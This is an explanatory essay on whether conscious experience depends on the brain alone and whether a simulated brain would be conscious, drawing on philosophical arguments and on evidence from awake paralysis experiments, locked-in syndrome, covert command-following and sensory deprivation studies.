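# Whether conscious experience depends on the brain alone, and whether a simulated brain would be conscious

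## The claim and the two steps it takes

A common argument in the philosophy of mind and the neuroscience of consciousness starts from a person who is fully paralysed in a dark, silent room but is still thinking, perhaps going over a tune in her head or worrying about her daughter. Many people infer that her experience depends on her brain alone, and that her body and surroundings affect it only through their effects on her brain. Some go further and conclude that a faithful computer simulation of her brain would have the same experience.

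In numbered lines, the argument is this:

1. Experience stays when bodily interaction with the world stops.
2. So the state of a person's brain fixes what that person experiences.
3. A faithful simulation of a brain reproduces whatever in the brain state matters to experience.
4. So the simulation has the same experience as the brain.

Lines 1 and 2 lead from the paralysed person to her brain, and lines 3 and 4 lead from her brain to a computer. The step to the computer needs its own premise, and different evidence is relevant to it, although people often take both steps together.

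### Experience and supervenience

Experience here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is an experience if there is something it is like for a subject to be in it. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) explains the notion by example, since researchers don't agree on a definition in terms of measurements, component concepts, or causes and effects. The sting when you pinch the back of your hand is an experience, and so is a tune you hum silently. Five minutes ago you knew that pomegranates are red, but that knowledge, though mental, wasn't an experience. Like the silent tune, felt thoughts and images count too, so the person in the dark room may still have experiences without any sights or sounds.

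Philosophers call line 2 a supervenience claim. A supervenes on B if no two things can differ in A without also differing in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies every microphysical detail of El Greco's *A View of Toledo*. Her copy must have the same colours in the same places, so the colours on a canvas supervene on its microphysical make-up. Authorship does not, because El Greco didn't paint the copy.

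The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* turns the definition round: B determines A when sameness in B implies sameness in A. Write $B(x)$ for the brain state of a subject $x$, and $E(x)$ for what $x$ experiences. Line 2 then becomes, for any two subjects $x$ and $y$:

$$B(x) = B(y) \;\Rightarrow\; E(x) = E(y)$$

The claim is that the same brain state always comes with the same experience. This link has to be more than a coincidence, and philosophers disagree about how much more. Some take it to be a law of nature, while others hold that it is true in every possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a Cartesian dualist, who thinks that mind and matter are distinct things, can accept some version of the claim. The argument about simulations needs only a law of nature, because the computer would run in our world, under its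 laws.

Internalism about experience is the view that what happens inside the brain fixes what an experience is like. Thompson and Cosmelli, who oppose the view, give two examples from philosophers who defend it in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011). Thomas Metzinger holds that a disembodied brain in a vat, with the right stimulation, could have exactly the kind of experience you have now. Ned Block holds that even a brain formed by a chance fluctuation of particles would have your experience if it were in the right state. He adds that this brain's states would not represent the same things as yours, so it might have an experience just like your memory of your mother without remembering anyone.

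Externalism about experience is the view that what an experience is like depends partly on the subject's surroundings, or on the history of the subject or its species. On this view, experience is more like authorship. Suppose the chance brain is in the same state as your brain when you taste coffee. An externalist can say that it tastes something else, or nothing, because neither it nor any ancestor has encountered coffee.

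On almost anyone's view, some mental facts depend on more than the brain. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, notes that a hallucination and a true perception could have exactly the same neural underpinnings, so *being a hallucination* does not supervene on the brain. Internalists can accept this without giving up their position, because the dispute is over what the two states are like for the subject, and they might be exactly alike in that respect.

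### From the paralysed person to her brain

Line 2 does not follow logically from line 1. If experience continues when interaction stops, then ongoing interaction is not *necessary* for experience, or at least not for all of it. Line 2 is a claim about what is *sufficient* for every detail of every experience. The person in the dark room has lost movement, sight and hearing, but she still has a heartbeat, hormones in her blood and decades of past life. Someone who thinks one of these is part of her experience can accept line 1 without accepting line 2.

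Such a person and an internalist disagree about what causes an experience and what constitutes it. A cause brings the experience about, and another cause could take its place, while a constituent is part of what the experience consists in. When a pianist strikes a key, her finger causes the note, and the mechanism of a player piano could do the same job. The vibration in the air can't be replaced in this way, because the sound consists in it. Block uses this distinction against the philosopher Alva Noë, who holds that perceiving is a skilled activity of the whole body. Block thinks the body's activity only causes the experience and a pattern of brain activity constitutes it.

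Another argument for line 2 doesn't rely on paralysed people. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin observes that experiences have fairly precise dates, such as 12:05 for Sam's toothache. He thinks the natural explanation is that an experience supervenes on physical events happening at the same time, and he concludes that brain activity at a time entirely determines experience at that time. The dates do support the claim that the events are concurrent, because they count against any view on which events long past are part of a present toothache. But they don't by themselves show that the concurrent events are all inside the skull, because Sam's heartbeat at 12:05 has a date too.

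Neuroscientists who work within the internalist picture look for neural correlates of consciousness. The neural correlate of an experience, such as seeing red, is the smallest set of neural events that is jointly sufficient for it. Block distinguishes a core correlate, which makes the difference between seeing red and seeing green, from a total correlate, which also includes whatever lets the subject experience anything at all. Studies of anaesthesia and coma suggest that the thalamus and the brain stem, both below the cortex, are crucial for having any experience. Thompson and Cosmelli explain that even the total correlate is sufficient only under background conditions, which normally include the environment and parts of the body outside the nervous system. Internalists count these conditions as causes of experience, whereas on the enactive view, which takes experience to be an activity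 of a living body in its environment, the body is a constituent of experience.

### From the brain to the computer

Now grant line 2 in full. It still implies nothing about computers.

A brain emulation is a computer simulation that copies how the parts of a brain act on one another, in as much detail as the purpose requires. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, credit the standard definition to Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Such a program might store a number for the voltage across each neuron's membrane and another for the strength of each synapse, and update them all together. The computer running it has transistors and charges in memory cells instead of neurons, ions and neurotransmitters. It is therefore not in the brain's physical state, so the left side of the formula is false and the formula implies nothing about the right side. As Bennett points out about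 supervenience in general, physical duplicates must be mental duplicates, but things that are not physical duplicates *may* be mental duplicates too. Line 2 is compatible with a simulation having your experience or having none.

To get to line 4, one has to add that experience depends only on some feature $F$ of the brain state, and that the computer has this feature as well. Line 3 packs these two claims together:

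- 3a. Any two systems alike in $F$ are alike in experience: $F(x) = F(y) \Rightarrow E(x) = E(y)$.
- 3b. The computer running the simulation has the same $F$ as the brain.

The usual candidate for $F$ is functional organisation, the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, whatever they are made of. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a toy example with two components, $x$ and $y$, each either on or off. At each time step, $x$ takes the previous value of $y$, and $y$ takes the previous value of $x$, flipped if the input is on. The output is the current value of $x$. The system could be built from relays or transistors with the same functional organisation. A lookup table listing the right output for every history of inputs would also give the same outputs, but it need not contain anything that plays the role of $y$, so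 there may be no component one could switch to change later outputs.

"Works the same way" can therefore mean several things, and most of the disagreement about 3a is over which of them counts. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar ranks the options by how much they require. Input-output functionalists require only that the system's outputs depend on its inputs as the brain's do, so a lookup table would pass. Pelczar defends a version of this view. Mainstream functionalists, whose view he calls dominant, also require the internal wiring to match at the level of neurons. Those he calls organicists require the biological processes themselves. If they are right, $F$ includes living electrochemistry, and 3b is false of every ordinary computer, however good the program.

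Even with functional organisation as $F$, 3b is a substantial claim. *Computational* functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience, is narrower than functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats it as resting on several claims that can be contested separately. One is that the brain's dynamics are computable in the relevant sense, which the paper regards as an open question. Kanai and Ma also require the machine's own physical states to stand in the right causal relations. It isn't enough that an observer can read the numbers in its memory as voltages. They conclude that if experience depends on an organisation of this sort, and the simulation really has it, then the simulation has the experience.

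Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the equality in 3b ever holds exactly. He argues that functional similarity comes in degrees, and that a process that takes a millisecond longer already differs a little. If $F$ is only approximately the same, the argument can still go through, but it needs the further assumption that small differences in $F$ make only small differences in experience, and line 4 weakens from "the same experience" to "a similar one". Pelczar builds an assumption of this kind into his official statement of functionalism.

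Two subjects in the same brain state share every feature of that state, so if $F$ is a feature of the brain alone, 3a already implies line 2. Someone with good reasons for 3a therefore doesn't need the example of the paralysed person. The converse does not hold, because line 2 is compatible with $F$ being the brain's entire chemistry. Someone can also reject line 2 and still believe that a simulation could be conscious, because $F$ might be spread over brain, body and surroundings. Kanai and Ma allow for this, since on their definition the system that a simulation has to match may be a brain or a wider whole of agent, body and world. If $F$ is spread out in this way, simulating the brain alone would not be enough, and the simulation would also have to include the body and surroundings.

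### A simulation of "any" brain state

The argument supports the conclusion that a simulation has whatever experience the simulated brain state has, which may be none. A brain in dreamless sleep or under deep anaesthesia is usually thought to have no experience, so a perfect simulation of it would have none either. People sometimes state the conclusion as "a simulation of any brain state would be conscious", which is literally false even if the argument is sound. Maudlin and Pelczar both avoid this mistake by adding the words "if any". Showing that a simulation is faithful to a brain is therefore not enough to show that it is conscious, because the brain it simulates must also be having an experience.

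### Who accepts what

Mainstream functionalists such as the philosopher David Chalmers accept both steps. Block accepts only the step to the brain, because he thinks the electrochemical way in which brains process information probably matters. Tononi and Koch (2015) also accept only that step. Their integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's intrinsic cause-effect structure, and it implies that a digital computer running a faithful brain simulation would experience next to nothing. Noë, Thompson and Cosmelli reject the step to the brain, because on their enactive view the living body is part of what realises experience.

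It is hard to say how many people hold each view. In early 2025 Caviola and Saad asked 67 people, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters, how likely it was that some brain simulations could in principle have experiences. The median answer was 88 per cent, but Caviola and Saad warn that their recruiting probably favoured people who find digital minds plausible or important. It is also easier to agree with the survey's claim than with line 4, because a simulation could have some experience without having the *same* experience as the brain it copies. For comparison, they cite a 2020 survey in which functionalism about consciousness was the most popular answer among philosophers of mind, with 36 per cent accepting or leaning towards it.

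## Experience during complete paralysis

The argument begins with the claim that experience continues when bodily interaction with the world stops. The most direct evidence comes from people who stayed awake while paralysed by a drug, an injury or a disease. Some were researchers who deliberately paralysed themselves.

### The curare experiment

Curare is a plant poison that hunters in Central and South America used to paralyse their prey. Normally an impulse travels down a motor nerve and releases the chemical acetylcholine, which binds to receptors on the muscle fibre and makes it contract. The active substance in curare, d-tubocurarine, blocks those receptors, so the muscle stays slack even when the impulse arrives. Signals for touch, pain, sight and hearing reach the brain without crossing a junction between nerve and muscle, and very little of the drug gets from the blood into the brain.

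People paralysed with curare have reported staying conscious, although they looked unconscious and many doctors long assumed the drug was an anaesthetic. *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, a history of the 1875 British inquiry into animal experiments, describes how the physiologist Claude Bernard questioned this assumption in the nineteenth century. He showed that a frog's limb still reacted to a pinprick if he had shielded it from the drug, and he cited survivors of curare poisoning who said they had been conscious throughout. *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, an episode of the physicians' podcast The Curious Clinicians, describes anaesthetists in the 1940s who still thought the drug sedated patients and who operated with only a local anaesthetic, or none. UCSF's *The Flying Death and Other Adventures in Anesthesia* (2016) reports that children who were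 old enough to talk complained afterwards that they had felt the whole operation.

In January 1946 the anaesthetist Scott Smith, who was 34 and healthy, tested on himself whether the drug d-tubocurarine sedates or only paralyses. His colleagues gave him 500 units over 33 minutes while an electroencephalograph (EEG) recorded the electrical activity at his scalp. Smith, Brown, Toman and Goodman published the result in 1947 as *The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine*.

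Smith and his colleagues had agreed that he would speak for as long as he could, then answer questions with whatever muscles still worked. The infusion began at 2:11 p.m. By 2:20 he could no longer speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers. At 2:26 he was still answering correctly and could feel pain, although he could no longer breathe for himself or open his eyes. When his colleagues lifted his eyelids, he saw double. Over the next twenty minutes he lost his remaining movements. His colleagues put a breathing tube into his windpipe at 2:45, and six minutes later gave him neostigmine, which reverses the paralysis. By six o'clock he felt weak but otherwise normal.

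Smith reported that he had felt everything and that the drug had not relieved the pain. According to The Curious Clinicians, he said in an interview thirty years later that he still remembered the choking sensation before the tube went in, and that he would have given anything for one deep breath.

Smith answered questions during most of the experiment, which is good evidence that he was conscious at the time. For the last stretch, when he could no longer signal, the only evidence is what he remembered afterward. The experiment also had only one subject, and he knew its purpose.

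### Later volunteers

Later researchers kept in contact with paralysed volunteers by inflating a blood-pressure cuff around one arm before injecting the drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of the hand, so the volunteer can signal with that hand while the rest of the body is paralysed. Higher Plane of Anesthesia's *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a survey of such experiments, describes a 2015 study in which Peter Schuller and colleagues used this method with ten volunteers who worked in anaesthesia, and who answered questions by hand while paralysed. The cuff can stay on only for a limited time, because a hand without blood also stops working, and a volunteer who can move one hand is, strictly, still interacting with the world. The best evidence therefore comes from combining answers given during paralysis with memories of periods when nothing moved at all.

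Topulos, Lansing and Banzett (1993) tested thinking and memory under what they called complete neuromuscular block, and The Bounds of Cognition (2010), a philosophy blog, quotes their findings. The subjects answered questions promptly and corrected the experimenter when he or she misunderstood an answer. They worked through a branching questionnaire to say what they needed, and afterwards they accurately recalled particular events in the room. The researchers found no impairment of consciousness, sensation, memory or the ability to make decisions. The corrections are especially good evidence of this, because subjects had to remember what they had meant, compare it with what the experimenter had understood, and keep trying until the two matched.

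The volunteers' moods varied a great deal. In *Visual experiences during paralysis* (Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2011), the six people kept on a ventilator said they had felt relaxed, alert and curious. In *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024), anxiety was common, and one volunteer thought he or she was going to die. One of the two drugs these volunteers took felt like a profound heaviness, and the other like lying comfortably at rest. So paralysis doesn't have one characteristic feel, and some people barely notice it until they try to move.

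*Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025) argues against the idea that paralysis dims consciousness a little because the brain might be less aroused when it receives fewer signals from the muscles. It rejects this partly because paralysing drugs spare the other sensory signals, and partly because trying and failing to move is distressing rather than sedating. The paper traces the idea to the "Liverpool technique", an older method of anaesthesia that relied mainly on deep paralysis and used less of the drugs that put patients to sleep.

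The sceptic can also point to brain monitors. Anaesthetists often use a device that condenses the EEG into a score between 0 and 100, and they usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. Higher Plane of Anesthesia describes a 2003 study in which three researchers paralysed themselves while awake, and their lowest scores ranged from 9 to 64.

Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, give a good reason to distrust EEG-based scores of awareness. They analysed recordings of six volunteers in ordinary wakefulness, in awake paralysis, and under deep sedation with paralysis. The drug, dose and laboratory match those of Whitham and colleagues, so these are probably the same six people. Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how hard a signal is to compress, separated ordinary wakefulness from sedation almost perfectly,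 but it classed every stretch of recording from the awake, paralysed volunteers as unaware. The power of the alpha rhythm misclassified only 7 per cent.

Complexity scores probably fall during paralysis because scalp electrodes also pick up electrical activity from muscles, which makes the signal more irregular. Without that activity, the signal looks like that of a sedated person. Halder and colleagues found the largest drop in complexity at the electrodes nearest the major muscles, as one would expect if the muscles were responsible. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of reduced consciousness, and they don't outweigh the volunteers' prompt and correct answers.

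### Whether perceiving requires moving

When you look at a face, your eyes jump from point to point several times a second. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that movement is part of seeing. Complete paralysis is an obvious test of this view, since it stops the eye muscles too.

In 1976, three members of John Stevens's team had themselves completely paralysed while awake and then tried to move their eyes (Agaoglu, 2020, *Highly cited publications on vision in which authors were also subjects?*). Their reports are hard to interpret. According to Whitham and colleagues, one fully paralysed subject found that the scene had changed position without seeing it move, and described the change as not necessarily visual.

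Whitham and colleagues used a simpler procedure with more subjects. They gave six volunteers 20 mg of cisatracurium, a modern relative of curare, and ventilated them through a mask in the throat. Electrodes near the eyes detected no activity in the eye muscles. When the experimenters lifted the volunteers' eyelids with a soft probe, all six had seemingly normal vision.

With the lights on, the volunteers tried to look back and forth between two people standing at the edges of their view. Four saw whichever face they tried to look at as clearly as if it were straight ahead. One saw the whole room shift in the direction they tried to look, and one noticed neither effect. The clarity seems to have been an illusion. When the researchers asked the last three volunteers to read an unfamiliar sentence, one could make out only a few words in the middle. Whitham and colleagues suggest that attention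 and the memory of familiar faces filled in the detail.

In the dark, the volunteers looked at a single small light and tried to look away from it. Neither the light nor their eyes moved, but four of the six saw the light move in the direction they were trying to look, one of them only when he tried to look towards the people he remembered standing there. Three could make the light appear to trace circles, triangles and a spiral, but a signature was too difficult.

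Whitham and colleagues attribute this to a copy of the motor command. When the brain sends a command to move the eyes, it also sends a copy to its visual areas, which use it to work out where things are. If the copy indicates that the eyes have turned left while the light is still at the centre of the retina, the brain infers that the light has moved left too. The unchanging scene in a bright room mostly overrides this inference, but a single point of light in the dark usually doesn't.

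They also consider another reading, based on Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's view that seeing is a skilled exploration of the environment. A person skilled at looking expects things to slide right when she looks left. When she tries to look left while paralyzed, the light doesn't slide, so she sees it as further left. This explanation doesn't require a separate copy of the command. On either reading, the attempt to look changed what the volunteers saw, although their eyes didn't move.

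*Is perceiving bodily action?* (Aizawa, 2019) argues that research on paralysis strongly challenges the claim that perceiving is bodily action. This is hard to dispute if the claim means that people perceive only while moving, since the paralyzed volunteers saw faces, heard instructions and felt touch while their muscles were still. But paralysis is compatible with a weaker claim. *Precis of Action in perception* (Noe, 2006) holds that the ability to perceive consists partly in knowing how one's movements would change what one senses, and a few minutes of paralysis don't take that knowledge away.

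The strongest evidence that vision does need movement comes from images that stay still on the retina. Witt and van der Wel (2024), in *Perception and Action*, describe an experiment in which Alfred Yarbus used a suction cup to attach a small picture to the eye. The picture moved with the eye, so its image always fell on the same part of the retina. The picture disappeared, and people saw nothing.

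An image fixed in place on the retina fades because visual neurons adapt to it. Many cells in the retina and further along the visual pathway fire strongly when the light falling on them changes, then less and less if it stays the same. Even when you stare at something, your eyes make tiny involuntary movements that keep shifting the image from cell to cell. Without that shifting, the signals for the image's edges die away.

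Five of the six paralysed volunteers noticed no fading of the faces they were looking at, and the sixth noticed only a little. Whitham and colleagues point out that nobody had clamped the volunteers' heads, and that the people they were looking at and the hand-held light can't have been perfectly still, so the images probably kept shifting slightly. In Yarbus's experiment, the picture vanished even though the subjects could move their eyes. Vision therefore needs the image on the retina to change, but other people's movement can cause that change when the viewer's own eyes can't move.

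Internalists can accept all of this. On their view, eye movements are a cause of seeing, and another cause can take their place. When the image fades, activity in the visual system also changes, so the fading isn't a case where experience changes while the brain state stays the same.

### Locked-in syndrome

The volunteers were paralysed for minutes, or about an hour at most, but patients with locked-in syndrome can live for years with near-total paralysis while awake and aware. The usual cause is damage to the pons, part of the brain stem, often from a stroke. The fibres that carry commands from the cortex to the face, throat and limbs run together through the front of the pons, so one injury there can cut nearly all of them. The pathways that carry sensation upwards, and the structures that keep the cortex awake, lie mostly further back and often survive.

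Most patients with locked-in syndrome keep some control of their eyes. Sideways eye movements usually fail because their control centre is in the pons, but the midbrain, just above it, controls looking up and down and helps raise the eyelids. Many patients answer questions by looking up or blinking, so there is little doubt that they are aware. *Locked-in Syndrome* (Adaes, 2015) dates the name to 1966 and reports that patients say the worst part is anxiously wanting to move or speak and being unable to.

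When paralysis is complete, the eyes stop moving too, and the patient loses the last ordinary means of answering. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) note in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* that this can prevent doctors from detecting consciousness at all. Complete paralysis can occur in advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, can also paralyse the whole body, but it may cause a loss of sensation as well.

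For years, researchers failed to get sentences from completely locked-in ALS patients through brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into choices on a computer. One hypothesis was that people stop forming intentions after a long time without normal input and output. If so, the first line of the argument might be true for an hour of paralysis but not for a year.

*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) reports a counterexample. Surgeons implanted two 64-electrode grids in the motor areas of one man's cortex, with his family's consent. At first, the researchers found no consistent signal when they asked him to imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, although the electrodes did respond when someone else moved his fingers.

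On the 86th day the researchers tried a new method, in which the computer converted the firing rate of selected neurons into the pitch of a tone and the man tried to raise or lower it. By day 98 he could match a target pitch, and from day 106 he could spell. A synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he answered yes by holding the tone high for about half a second and no by holding it low. In the training rounds just before spelling, 86.6 per cent of 5,700 trials were correct.

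He spelled about one character a minute. He tried on 107 days, but three independent raters judged the output intelligible on only 44 of them. Still, it is hard to explain what he spelled on those days unless he was thinking and feeling. He wanted his head higher when visitors came, socks at night, and an album by the band Tool played loud. He told his four-year-old son that he loved him. On day 462 he wrote that he wanted a new bed, and to come along to a barbecue the next day.

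A single patient is enough to refute the claim that experience can't survive in this condition, though not to show that it usually does. His sentences are direct evidence only for the days on which he produced them, which leaves some doubt about the time before he could spell. He had to understand the instructions and try to follow them before he could control the tone, so he must have had at least some intentions before it gave him back a way to act and hear the result. The tone therefore can't have revived all his intentions, as someone who thinks the mind needs such feedback might argue.

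### Covert command-following

Some patients with severe brain injuries show no visible response to commands, yet their brain activity changes as expected when they are asked to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. Neurologists call this cognitive motor dissociation. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for it in 353 adults at six centres, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), EEG or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 per cent) showed this brain response.

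This figure isn't the share of apparently unconscious patients who turn out to be conscious, because just over half of the 60 already showed some sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes. The paper's percentages imply that about 28 of roughly 140 patients diagnosed with coma or vegetative state, or one in five, did the task. *Can she hear me?* (2026), an article on whether such patients suffer, puts the proportion in the vegetative state at up to one in four, which is a little high by these numbers.

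The tests also miss many people. Among 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, only 38 per cent showed a response on fMRI or EEG. The tasks last minutes and require language, memory and sustained attention, and the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. Rates ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across centres, which used different methods and recruited patients differently. A positive result is good evidence that someone understood and kept trying, but we can conclude little from a negative one.

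These patients provide less clear evidence for the first line of the argument than the volunteers do, because injury has affected their brains as well as their ability to act. But they do show how little one can infer when a patient doesn't respond to commands. The bedside examination alone would not have shown that any of the 60 could follow commands.

### What paralysis removes and what it leaves

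Paralysis removes voluntary movement and the feedback that comes from it, but a paralysed person's surroundings still affect them. A paralysed woman can't turn her head to see who came in, or squeeze a hand and feel it squeeze back, but she still hears the door and feels the hand. Her chest also still rises and falls, because a ventilator inflates her lungs.

Processes inside her body also keep affecting what she feels. Her heart beats, blood brings oxygen and hormones to her brain, and her organs send signals along their nerves. *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans* (Banzett, Lansing and colleagues, 1990) found that breathlessness doesn't depend on the breathing muscles. When carbon dioxide rose in the blood of paralysed subjects, they still felt an urgent need to breathe. Many researchers had thought that breathlessness came from these muscles,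 because fully paralysed people can tolerate holding their breath for a long time. In *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* (Gandevia, Killian and colleagues, 1993), three paralysed subjects rated the discomfort of breathlessness on a ten-point scale as their carbon dioxide increased.

The brain also keeps issuing motor commands. When Gandevia's subjects tried to move a limb, they felt great effort, as though the limb were immensely heavy. *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, a philosophical paper on the experience of trying, quotes their reports that the limb then seemed to drift the wrong way, so that an attempt to bend the fingers felt like a slight straightening. The experience of trying to move therefore doesn't depend on feeling the intended movement happen.

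Before they were paralyzed, everyone in these studies had learned to see and hear while reaching, walking and turning their heads, and their brains had developed along with those activities. The studies therefore don't show whether someone who had never moved could see a face as the participants did.

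## Experience with little or no sensory input

Evidence on whether experience needs sensory input has to come from people whose input drops sharply or who have lost one source of it altogether. Paralysis can't provide this evidence, because it stops a person's movements but leaves the senses working.

Philosophers imagined people without sensory input long before anyone experimented with reducing it. Zilio (2022), in *A Ghost in the Shell or an Anatomically Constrained Phenomenon?*, describes the "floating man" of the medieval philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully grown and suspended in the air, with his limbs apart and numb and nothing to perceive. Avicenna thought the man could still think of himself. In the twentieth century, Elizabeth Anscombe used a sensory-deprivation tank in a similar thought experiment. Real experiments are less extreme because they reduce a person's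 sensory input without ending it, and the person has already spent years seeing, hearing and touching things.

### The McGill isolation experiments

In 1951 psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began to study what happens to people when almost nothing around them changes. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, the research had a practical reason, since people watching radar screens often missed a blip after hours without one, and drivers crashed on monotonous highways. For $20 a day, students lay on soft beds in soundproofed cubicles. Translucent goggles let in diffuse light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled their sense of touch. In *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment*, Bexton, Heron and Scott (1954) reported that their subjects did worse on tests of thinking, couldn't concentrate, lost track of time and place, and had intense visual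 imagery.

*Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955), a doctoral thesis from the same university, describes the images in more detail. Doane isolated 13 male students for periods meant to last three to six days. A lamp stayed on and the fans hummed. The students took off the cuffs and gloves for meals and trips to the toilet but kept the mask on throughout.

Nine of the 13 students had visual hallucinations. Typically, a student with his eyes closed noticed something that seemed to be in front of him, and he didn't think he was imagining it. The simplest hallucinations were patches of light and thin lines, followed by patterns like wallpaper, then objects such as animals or ships, and for some students whole landscapes and groups of people. The first report came between half an hour and 55 hours after the start, and at about 31 hours on average. Doane also reviewed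 the records of 29 earlier McGill subjects. Eighteen had hallucinations that he could date, four were confident they had had none, and seven couldn't say when the images came or whether they had been awake.

The students had little control over what they saw. When Doane asked one of them to see a bottle of beer, the student saw an empty, upside-down bottle.

Doane thought the hallucinations came from neurons that had become too sensitive. When a chain of neurons loses its normal input, the later neurons start to respond to weaker and weaker signals, and eventually may fire without any signal from the senses. This takes longer the further a neuron is from where the input was lost. Visual areas close to the input would therefore become active before areas that process faces and scenes, which would explain why people usually saw lines before landscapes.

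Four other students wore only the mask. They walked about, talked and listened to the radio, and two of them still hallucinated. One of them first hallucinated while out for a walk. So being unable to see shapes can be enough to cause hallucinations, even without silence or solitude.

Complete darkness seems to be less effective than a blank glow at producing hallucinations. Doane put five persistent hallucinators in the dark. Their images became more vivid for a few minutes and then faded, and within two hours three of the five saw nothing. Samson (1966) suggests why darkness and silence often have milder effects than a constant, featureless stimulus. Sensory receptors fire spontaneously, and they may do so more in the dark than under a steady glow. If so, the optic nerve still carries plenty of activity in a dark room. A simpler possibility, Samson adds, is that people are more used to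 the dark.

### How much of this was expectation

Doane showed the students the apparatus beforehand and asked them to report any "visual images", so they must have had a fair idea of what he was looking for. Other laboratories gave their subjects a panic button or an intimidating release form to sign. The psychologists Orne and Scheibe (1964) suspected that such things led people to expect an unpleasant experience, and that this expectation produced some of the effects.

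They tested this by presenting the cues without the deprivation. Twenty male students each spent four hours alone in a small, well-lit room with a desk, two comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. They could move around, and they could hear cars and birdsong outside. For ten of them, an experimenter in a white coat took a medical history beside a tray labelled "Emergency Tray". These men signed a release form and had a red button marked "Emergency Alarm". For the other ten, the experimenter wore ordinary clothes and told them that they were a control group and could knock on the window to get out.

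Each man took ten tests, nearly all of them both before and after the four hours. Orne and Scheibe chose these tests because earlier researchers had used them to show the effects of deprivation. On 13 of 14 scores, the men with the alarm button did worse or changed more in the predicted direction. Only six of the differences were significant, even at a lenient 10 per cent threshold, but the overall pattern would be very unlikely by chance (p = .001). The men with the button also reported more strange experiences, such as walls that wavered, coloured spots, and a buzz from the light that sometimes swelled until it sounded like a jackhammer. One man pressed the button and gave "disorganization of senses" as one of his reasons.

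This experiment was small, and the experimenter who interviewed the men afterwards knew which group each was in, but it still makes the early findings hard to accept as reported. Orne and Scheibe were clear, though, that their results didn't show what real deprivation does, because nobody in their experiment was deprived. Most of the distortions their subjects reported were also mild, such as a wavering wall, which is much less elaborate than a landscape with people in it. Expectation doesn't easily explain Doane's results in the dark either. A student who was seeing things because he thought he should would probably have kept seeing them when the experimenter removed the last of the light.

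Whether monotony or expectation produced the images also matters little to the argument about the brain. A student who saw a ship because he expected to see things still had a visual experience of a ship without any light in the shape of a ship reaching his eyes. The objection weakens the argument only if the students didn't really see what they described. Orne and Scheibe didn't think this of their own subjects, because they thought social cues could change what a person experiences as well as what he says about it.

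Later researchers have found similar effects, which sometimes appeared much faster. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes a study in which people reported more hallucinations and paranoid thoughts after a short stay in a deprivation chamber, especially if they were already prone to hallucinate. The researchers gave them a panic button, so Orne and Scheibe's objection also applies to this study. Mind Hacks also mentions a 2004 study in which healthy people had visual hallucinations after wearing a blindfold for 96 hours.

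### Flotation

A flotation tank removes some sensations that a person lying in bed still has. The person lies in the dark in shallow water containing enough Epsom salt to make floating effortless. The water is at skin temperature, about 35 °C, which makes it hard to feel where the body ends and the water begins.

In *Induction of altered states of consciousness during Floatation-REST*, Hruby, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) compared a floatation tank with a warm waterbed in a dark, soundproof room to find out what the water adds to darkness and quiet. Fifty healthy people, half of them women, spent 60 minutes in each on different days, in varying order. Afterwards they filled in a 53-item questionnaire about their state of consciousness and answered questions about how time had passed. They also chose one of seven drawings of a human body, with outlines from faint to strong, to show how clearly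 they had felt their body's edges. After floating, people felt more relaxed, less anxious and less tired than after the waterbed. They also reported a more distorted sense of time and had felt the edges of their bodies less clearly.

This is a better comparison than the early experiments made, because both rooms were dark and quiet. But it doesn't rule out the effects of expectation, since participants knew when they were in the tank and had tried both conditions beforehand. Many had also heard about the study by word of mouth, so they may well have had an idea of what floating is supposed to feel like.

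Hruby, Wittmann and colleagues (2026), in *The micro-phenomenology of Floatation-REST*, interviewed 14 people straight after a float. At first most could feel exactly where their skin began. Later they lost track of time and of their position in the tank, and their bodily sensations and thoughts faded. One person couldn't tell whether they were lying down, standing, or floating face down. All 14 regularly practised something like meditation or yoga, and the interviewer asked each to pick out a notable moment, so we can't tell from the interviews how common such moments are.

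In *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, Turner (2020) suggests that someone in a deprivation tank might be aware of a thought and nothing else, with no image, inner voice or bodily feeling. He argues that if this can happen, experience doesn't require the brain to process sensory signals, so a conscious AI, if one could exist, wouldn't need a body.

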